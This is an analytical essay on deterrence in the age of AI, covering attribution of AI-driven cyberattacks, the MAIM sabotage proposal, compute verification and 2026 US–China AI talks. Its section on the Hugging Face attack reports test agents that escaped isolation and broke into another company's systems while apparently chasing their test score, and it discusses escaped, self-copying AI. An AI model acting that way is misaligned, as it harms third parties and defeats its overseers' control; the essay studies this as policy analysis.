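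Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world, and its published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on sites its nuclear forces need in order to retaliate. Neither deterred Ukraine from attacking Russia's bombers. Russia responded with missiles and drones, which it had already been firing at Ukraine for more than three years. Ukraine was already suffering most of what Russia could do to it short of nuclear war, so the threat of further conventional attacks added little. A nuclear threat was hard to believe because the attack left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched. The bombers had also been launching conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to destroy them.

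The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a country at peace would risk such an attack, but better evidence that an owner can lose expensive weapons to cheap ones it could not see coming. If a rival could do the same to most of a country's nuclear forces at once, the chance that enough of them survive to retaliate (s) would fall. Submarines at sea and missiles in silos, however, are much harder for small drones to reach.

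Ukraine hid its preparations but claimed the attack the same day. Another attacker might not claim responsibility. A drone that needs no pilot also needs no radio link, which removes one way of tracing it. Investigators would still have the wreckage, the trucks and any drivers they could find.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their cyber abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

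METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. OpenAI also published a technical report.

This case was easy to attribute in one respect, because the company responsible had records of its agents' actions and was willing to publish its findings. But such records help only if someone examines them and knows what to look for, and it still took a week after the attack ended to make the connection.

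A week might be too long if the victim were a government. Suppose AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese military network during a crisis. Chinese investigators might correctly trace the attack to the United States within hours and wrongly conclude that the American government had ordered it. The American government might truthfully deny this before it knew where the attack had come from, but China would have little reason to believe the denial.

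### What developers' logs can show

Developers have also traced deliberate misuse of their models. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it reported a larger campaign that it had detected in September. The attackers used Claude to carry out most of the campaign, which targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the organisations and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

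Such tracing is possible because a closed model runs on computers that its developer or a partner controls, so they can record the content, time and account of each request. The developer can then link attacks on different victims, each of whom would see only part of the activity. But the logs identify only an account, which may be stolen or registered under a false name. Some security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its conclusion.

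If an attacker runs an open-weight model on computers it owns or rents, the developer never receives the requests and has no record of them to search. Victims would still have traces of the attack in their own networks, and a company that rented computers to the attacker would have records, though these might show only that a customer had used a lot of computing power. If many attackers used the same model, their attacks might also look alike, which would make it harder to identify an attacker from the style of an attack.

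Suppose investigators identify 60% of attackers who use a closed model but only 20% of those who run a model privately. If half of attackers use each kind, investigators identify 40% overall. As private models improve, attackers who fear punishment have good reason to switch to them. If all of them did, investigators would identify only 20% of them, just below the roughly 21% at which deterrence failed in the first section's worked case. Those still using closed models would be careless or unafraid of punishment, so a developer's success in catching them would be little evidence of how often the rest are caught. In the model of imperfect attribution, this kind of uncertainty makes other attackers bolder too.

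### When no human ordered the attack

A threat of punishment works only if someone can receive it and decide not to attack. If a person tells an AI agent to break into a network, that person is the obvious one to threaten, however much of the work the agent does. After the attack on Hugging Face, there was no such person to punish. Some employees had designed the test and others were responsible for isolating the agents, but none had chosen to attack anyone.

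A government could threaten the company instead. A company has money, staff and a reputation to lose, and it can usually make an accident less likely by testing its models more carefully or delaying a release. The threat would work more like a fine for unsafe working conditions than like nuclear deterrence, because it could make the company take precautions that prevent an attack but would not discourage a decision to attack.

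Heavy penalties might also discourage a company from admitting what its agents had done, much as they might discourage a country from reporting stolen nuclear material. A government could reduce this problem by punishing concealment more severely than the accident. That would work only if the government had a fair chance of discovering the accident without the company's help, which is least likely when the model runs on private computers.

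Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies' agents interact. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that some harms arise from such interactions and cannot be traced to any single agent. If one company's agent found a weakness, a second company's passed it on and a third's exploited it, each company could say that its own system had done little harm. Making all three fully liable would give each a reason to be careful, but it might also keep careful companies out of the market.

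One could also try to deter the AI system itself. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* doubts that this would work on a highly capable system outside human control. Sanctions and lawsuits would have little effect on such a system, and even force might do little damage if the system had copied itself to many places. The paper recommends watching for such systems, keeping defensive plans out of their training data, and preparing teams and equipment in case one escapes.

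An AI system that plans ahead might still be deterred if it expected an attack to end in a shutdown that would stop it from finishing its task. But the people making the threat would need to know what the system was trying to achieve and whether it expected them to carry out the threat. In the inequality, they would have to estimate G and R for an attacker whose aims even its developer may not understand. The Hugging Face agents seem to have been pursuing a high test score, which nobody would have thought to threaten in advance. Better isolation would have stopped them regardless of their goal.

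## Deterring rivals from building advanced AI

Governments may also try to deter each other from building advanced AI. The nearest precedent is the preventive strike on a nuclear programme. But an AI project is harder to recognise as a threat than a nuclear weapon, because what one country sees as a bid for dominance may look to another like an ordinary commercial investment.

### The MAIM proposal

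In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. The only country with superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than rivals could respond, perhaps including defences that made rivals' nuclear missiles useless. If a country lost control of its superintelligence, everyone would be in danger. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

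They think the most likely route to such a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country only months ahead could use a recursion to leave its rivals far behind.

Rivals would respond in steps, each of which gives the other side a chance to back down. They would begin with espionage and then move to covert sabotage, for instance by corrupting a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. If that failed, they could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. Finally, they would threaten targets unrelated to AI.

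Despite its name, MAIM resembles a preventive attack more than mutual assured destruction. Most steps on the ladder deter by denial, because they threaten to make the project fail. Only the last is clearly punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and hope it would last for some years, until countries could agree on something more stable.

Several measures are meant to keep escalating sabotage from leading to war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid protecting them so heavily that only a large attack could disable them. They would also let rivals check that a data centre was serving ordinary customers and not using AI to develop more advanced AI.

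None of this would restrain terrorists, who have no large data centre to lose and can use a model that somebody else trained. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore pair MAIM with non-proliferation, which means tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and building safeguards into models. A pause at the frontier would make non-proliferation more urgent, because it would give open-weight models time to catch up. These models have recently trailed the best closed models by only months at cyber tasks.

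The two aims also conflict. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who favours MAIM should not want AI companies to adopt the highest standard of security, because rivals need to be able to spy on projects and sabotage them. Companies would have to keep out terrorists and criminals while remaining vulnerable to Chinese or American intelligence services. That balance is hard to achieve, and spies with enough access to watch a model can often steal it.

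### Whether higher stakes bring restraint

More lethal nuclear weapons make retaliation more painful. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects, higher stakes mainly increase what a rival could gain from building advanced AI, while its loss from sabotage stays about the same.

Suppose a successful project would leave a country better off by V than if it had held back, and a sabotaged one would cost it K. If b is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the expected gain from going ahead is (1 − b)V − bK. Holding back is better when

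b > V/(V + K)

| Value of success (V) | Cost of being sabotaged (K) | Chance of stopping the project needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 83% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why total stakes are a problem for MAIM. If V rises tenfold and K does not, sabotage has to be almost certain to work. A country could restore the balance by threatening much heavier punishment, but that is the most dangerous part of the ladder. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches the same conclusion, arguing that sabotage would probably only delay a project, so a threat strong enough to deter would have to include attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

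Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that a country which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the formula, K is then close to zero, and even a 99% chance of sabotage does not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. They argue that the rival would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but in making it they largely give up the claim that the threat alone would be enough.

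V also depends on fear, since much of the reason to race may be the belief that a rival will get there first. If 80 of a V of 100 comes from that fear, reassurance that the rival has stopped cuts V to 20, and the chance of successful sabotage needed to deter falls from 83% to 50%. Fear of losing control of the technology lowers V as well. A project with an even chance of gaining 100 and losing 100 has an expected value of zero, so leaders who believed those odds would need little deterring. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. If governments came to share that view, it might restrain them more than the threat of sabotage would.

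High stakes can also make a country more willing to attack. In the earlier condition for preventive war, p·L > C, raising the loss L from 100 to 1,000 while the cost C stays at 20 lowers the threshold for p from 20% to 2%, so even a weak suspicion would justify an attack. This applies better to covert sabotage than to missiles, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons that would probably survive a first strike. For an open attack on either country, C could be as large as L.

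### When less computing is needed

Only a few countries can now build data centres large enough to train the most advanced models, so there are few projects to watch. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how such gains would affect an international agreement. It reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

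Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 such chips today. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, the project would drop below the satellite threshold in a little over two years. A developer could get below the threshold sooner by using a tenth of the chips for ten times as long.

More countries could then try to build advanced AI. If each has a 2% chance per year of starting a secret project that nobody detects, the yearly chance of at least one such project is 4% with two countries and 33% with twenty. Some of those countries might also be hard to deter with threats of sabotage. Delaney points out that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, has more reason than China to sabotage other countries' projects and less AI development of its own to lose if they sabotage it in return.

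While the leading countries are still racing to build advanced AI, a small hidden project is unlikely to give anyone a monopoly, because rivals with huge data centres will probably stay ahead. Such a project becomes much more valuable once those countries have agreed to stop. Falling computing requirements therefore threaten a MAIM regime more when it is working than after it has failed.

### What rivals can see

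Hiding nuclear missiles usually strengthens deterrence by protecting the ability to retaliate, but hiding an AI project weakens MAIM because rivals can't threaten a project they don't know about and may attack a harmless one by mistake.

Large data centres are hard to hide. They need a lot of electricity and rows of cooling equipment, and Hendrycks and Khoja say they give off too much heat to put underground easily. But a better algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' heads and files. Someone who steals a model's weights leaves the owner's copy intact and can run the stolen copy in another country. A developer could also spread its training over many small sites.

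A developer that disperses its computing still risks discovery. If it divides 100 megawatts of computing among 20 sites and each has an independent 10% chance of being found, rivals have an 88% chance of finding at least one. That discovery might lead them to the rest. The developer also has to move large amounts of data between the sites, which slows training and leaves traces.

Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a country's visible computing power is a poor guide to its progress in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A country that counted only chips and data centres could miss the next such advance, or wrongly conclude that a rival preparing a national cloud service was seeking dominance. Arnold adds that progress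 could come faster than spies can report it, and that American intelligence would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites.

His last objection is that spying could make the rivalry worse. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also steal the methods for building it. Each side therefore has good reason to catch the other's spies and to spread false information about its own progress, which leaves both less sure of what the other is doing. If each also believes the other might attack on suspicion, each has a reason to attack first.

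Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say the danger comes from racing for superintelligence and exists with or without MAIM. That is true of surprise breakthroughs but less convincing about secrecy, because a country that expects sabotage has another reason to hide its work, as Iran did when it put an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

### Red lines

A nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction relies on this clarity and that MAIM has nothing like it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, and say that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing their successors without human help.

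MIRI has two main objections. First, a recursion comes very late. If it took only weeks, rivals might not detect it and agree on a response in time. Second, AI research becomes automated gradually, so a developer can move towards the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Even the developer may not know how close it is, because people often find ways to make a model more capable after training.

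Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested where that line is. Delaney similarly points out that Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot them down, but still flies more carefully than it would if it faced no consequences.

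An ambiguous threat can deter when both sides agree on which kind of act is forbidden and are unsure only about how much of it the other will tolerate. Bringing down a power grid is plainly hostile, but using AI to speed up research is normal practice at every leading laboratory. Rivals may ignore a vague threat against such an ordinary activity until the threatening side has acted on it a few times.

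Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the first acts of sabotage may have to serve as the warning. They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since sabotage ruins a training run whoever carries it out. But these claims are in tension, because sabotage can't serve as a warning if the victim mistakes it for a software fault, as Iran did with its centrifuges for more than a year, or blames the wrong country.

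MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Rivals could then see a violation long before it became dangerous. But countries would also give up much of the benefit of advanced AI, or at least wait longer for it.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These cases show that governments are willing to attempt sabotage, but the results are not very encouraging, since Iran went on enriching uranium and North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

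AI projects may recover from attacks more easily than nuclear ones. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and can go back to the last good copy if someone corrupts the model. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. It thinks a similar attack on chips would also be incomplete, since operators could switch off the power once they noticed. Missiles would do more damage but would have to hit many sites.

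If saboteurs destroyed one month's progress in every three, a two-year project would take three years. If the United States and China did this to each other, both would slow by a third and neither would gain on the other. MIRI's essay describes a similar outcome in tabletop exercises, where players acting as the two governments regularly sabotaged each other's projects but never halted them. The sample was small, as the essay notes, and the results of such games depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

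Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic because most laboratories have lax security and the chip supply chain is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. Both weaknesses are real, but governments and companies can improve security, and an attack on the supply chain would hurt many countries that have no dangerous AI project.

*Against racing to AGI* regards MAIM as preferable to a race because it would slow both sides down. But it warns that AI could improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, only missiles would be left, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Without milder options, a country's first move would have to be an act of war.

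### An estimate of whether MAIM will happen

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI development by at least six months. If both hold, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that all three claims are true.

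He finds good arguments on both sides of each claim. China might not believe in superintelligence until too late, or might expect to catch up by stealing the model. It would also fear escalation, and missile strikes on civilian data centres are far outside what governments now consider acceptable. But China would have little reason to trust American promises, because no promise made today could bind a future United States too powerful for anyone to resist.

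The 25% is the chance that sabotage delays the United States and the United States then gives way. By his figures, the chance of the delay alone is 42%. That leaves about a 17% chance that China does serious damage and the United States carries on regardless. MAIM would therefore produce about two such failures, some of which could end in war, for every three successes. These probabilities are one person's judgements, and small changes to them matter. If each of the three were ten points lower, the 25% would fall to 15%, and if each were ten points higher, it would rise to 39%.

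### Can anyone verify an agreement on AI?

Verification could make sabotage unnecessary, because a country that can see its rival has stopped has less to fear from stopping too. Many people doubt that this is possible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, quotes an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance was asked about a pause. He said he did not know the answer, because China might not pause as well.

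Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks for inspectors: making sure that known data centres follow the rules, that newly made chips go only to those data centres, and that no large stock of existing chips stays hidden. They think the first two are technically feasible, but the third becomes impossible as the computing needed for a violation falls.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory they need. No one can currently build a secret factory for such chips.

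Existing chips are harder to account for. The research organisation Epoch AI has catalogued large data centres using satellite images, building permits and company documents. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these data centres hold only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency should do better. Epoch AI has also traced about 78% of the chips to the companies that own them, but between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. A million of them would be enough for a hundred data centres, each about the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

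Inspectors can do more inside a known data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use now, with a long record in nuclear safeguards, though it takes many people and shows only what is happening during the visit. The strictest form of auditing, which would continuously look for deliberate deception, is not yet feasible.

Cankaya and colleagues propose to close part of that gap with a device that records everything entering or leaving a data centre. It would turn each message into a hash, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters them. The operator would keep the messages and the inspectors would keep the codes. The inspectors could then select some codes and require the operator to show, in a secure facility, that the messages behind them came from permitted work. Simple optical splitters would let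 each side watch what the other receives, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with.

Checking a sample is enough to catch frequent cheating. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 10,000 is false, the chance drops to 27%, and inspectors would need about 32,000 checks for a 96% chance. The device would make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the work itself. Guards or cameras would also be needed to ensure that no other cable or transmitter carries data off the site. Nobody has built the device yet, though the paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

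| Method | What it can detect | What it would miss | How far it has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites | Epoch AI has used it to catalogue large sites |
| Chip tracking | New chips that go astray | Chips sold before tracking began | Partial records of ownership exist |
| On-site inspection | Violations at a known site during a visit | Hidden sites and work between visits | Long used for nuclear material |
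| Recording network traffic | Undeclared results leaving a data centre | Work whose results stay inside | A design only |
| Rerunning declared work | False accounts of what a model was trained on | Work the operator never declared | Researchers still find exact repetition difficult |

None of these methods measures progress in algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that if an agreement controlled only computing, AI would keep improving through better methods and data. The paper considers how inspectors might check restrictions on research itself. Researchers need computing to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could focus on a limited number of experts and machines. This approach would work less well if AI systems did much of the research.

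The claim that AI development can't be verified is therefore too broad. Rivals could probably verify a halt to the largest training runs within a few years if they let in inspectors, who could, as a last resort, confirm that a data centre had no power. They cannot now verify that nobody is improving an algorithm or running a few thousand chips in a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out law, trade secrets and national pride, which may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems.

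MIRI thinks the path from MAIM to verification is circular, because countries need inspections to know when to threaten sabotage, but MAIM relies on that threat to obtain the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries can already spy and sabotage well enough to start the process. There is little public evidence either way.

### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI without any public threat of sabotage. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would cover ways of testing advanced models before release and include a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times,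 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

The alert channel could help if AI agents from one country broke into the other's networks without orders, but it would do much less to show whether either country was close to superintelligence.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that the two had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI always to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither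 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding limits how armed forces use AI, but not how advanced a model either country may build.

The United States and China remain competitors in advanced AI. Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and at the summit Trump rejected any international regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology. Three days before the meeting, his government had restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a worsening dispute despite the friendly ceremony.

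The chip restrictions could affect deterrence because they slow China's progress, which gives the United States more time, but also give China more reason to fear being left behind. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may still buy because China is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks China is many years behind. If China succeeds, the world will have a second source of advanced chips, and tracking new chips will no longer depend on a handful of companies in countries friendly to the United States.

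Restraint by individual companies would not fill this gap. If an American developer paused its training, China could not tell whether the pause was real, how long it would last or whether another American company had carried on. The pause would reassure China only if outsiders could check it, which would require much the same inspections as a treaty.

Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The issues left over from Shenzhen were mainly tariffs.
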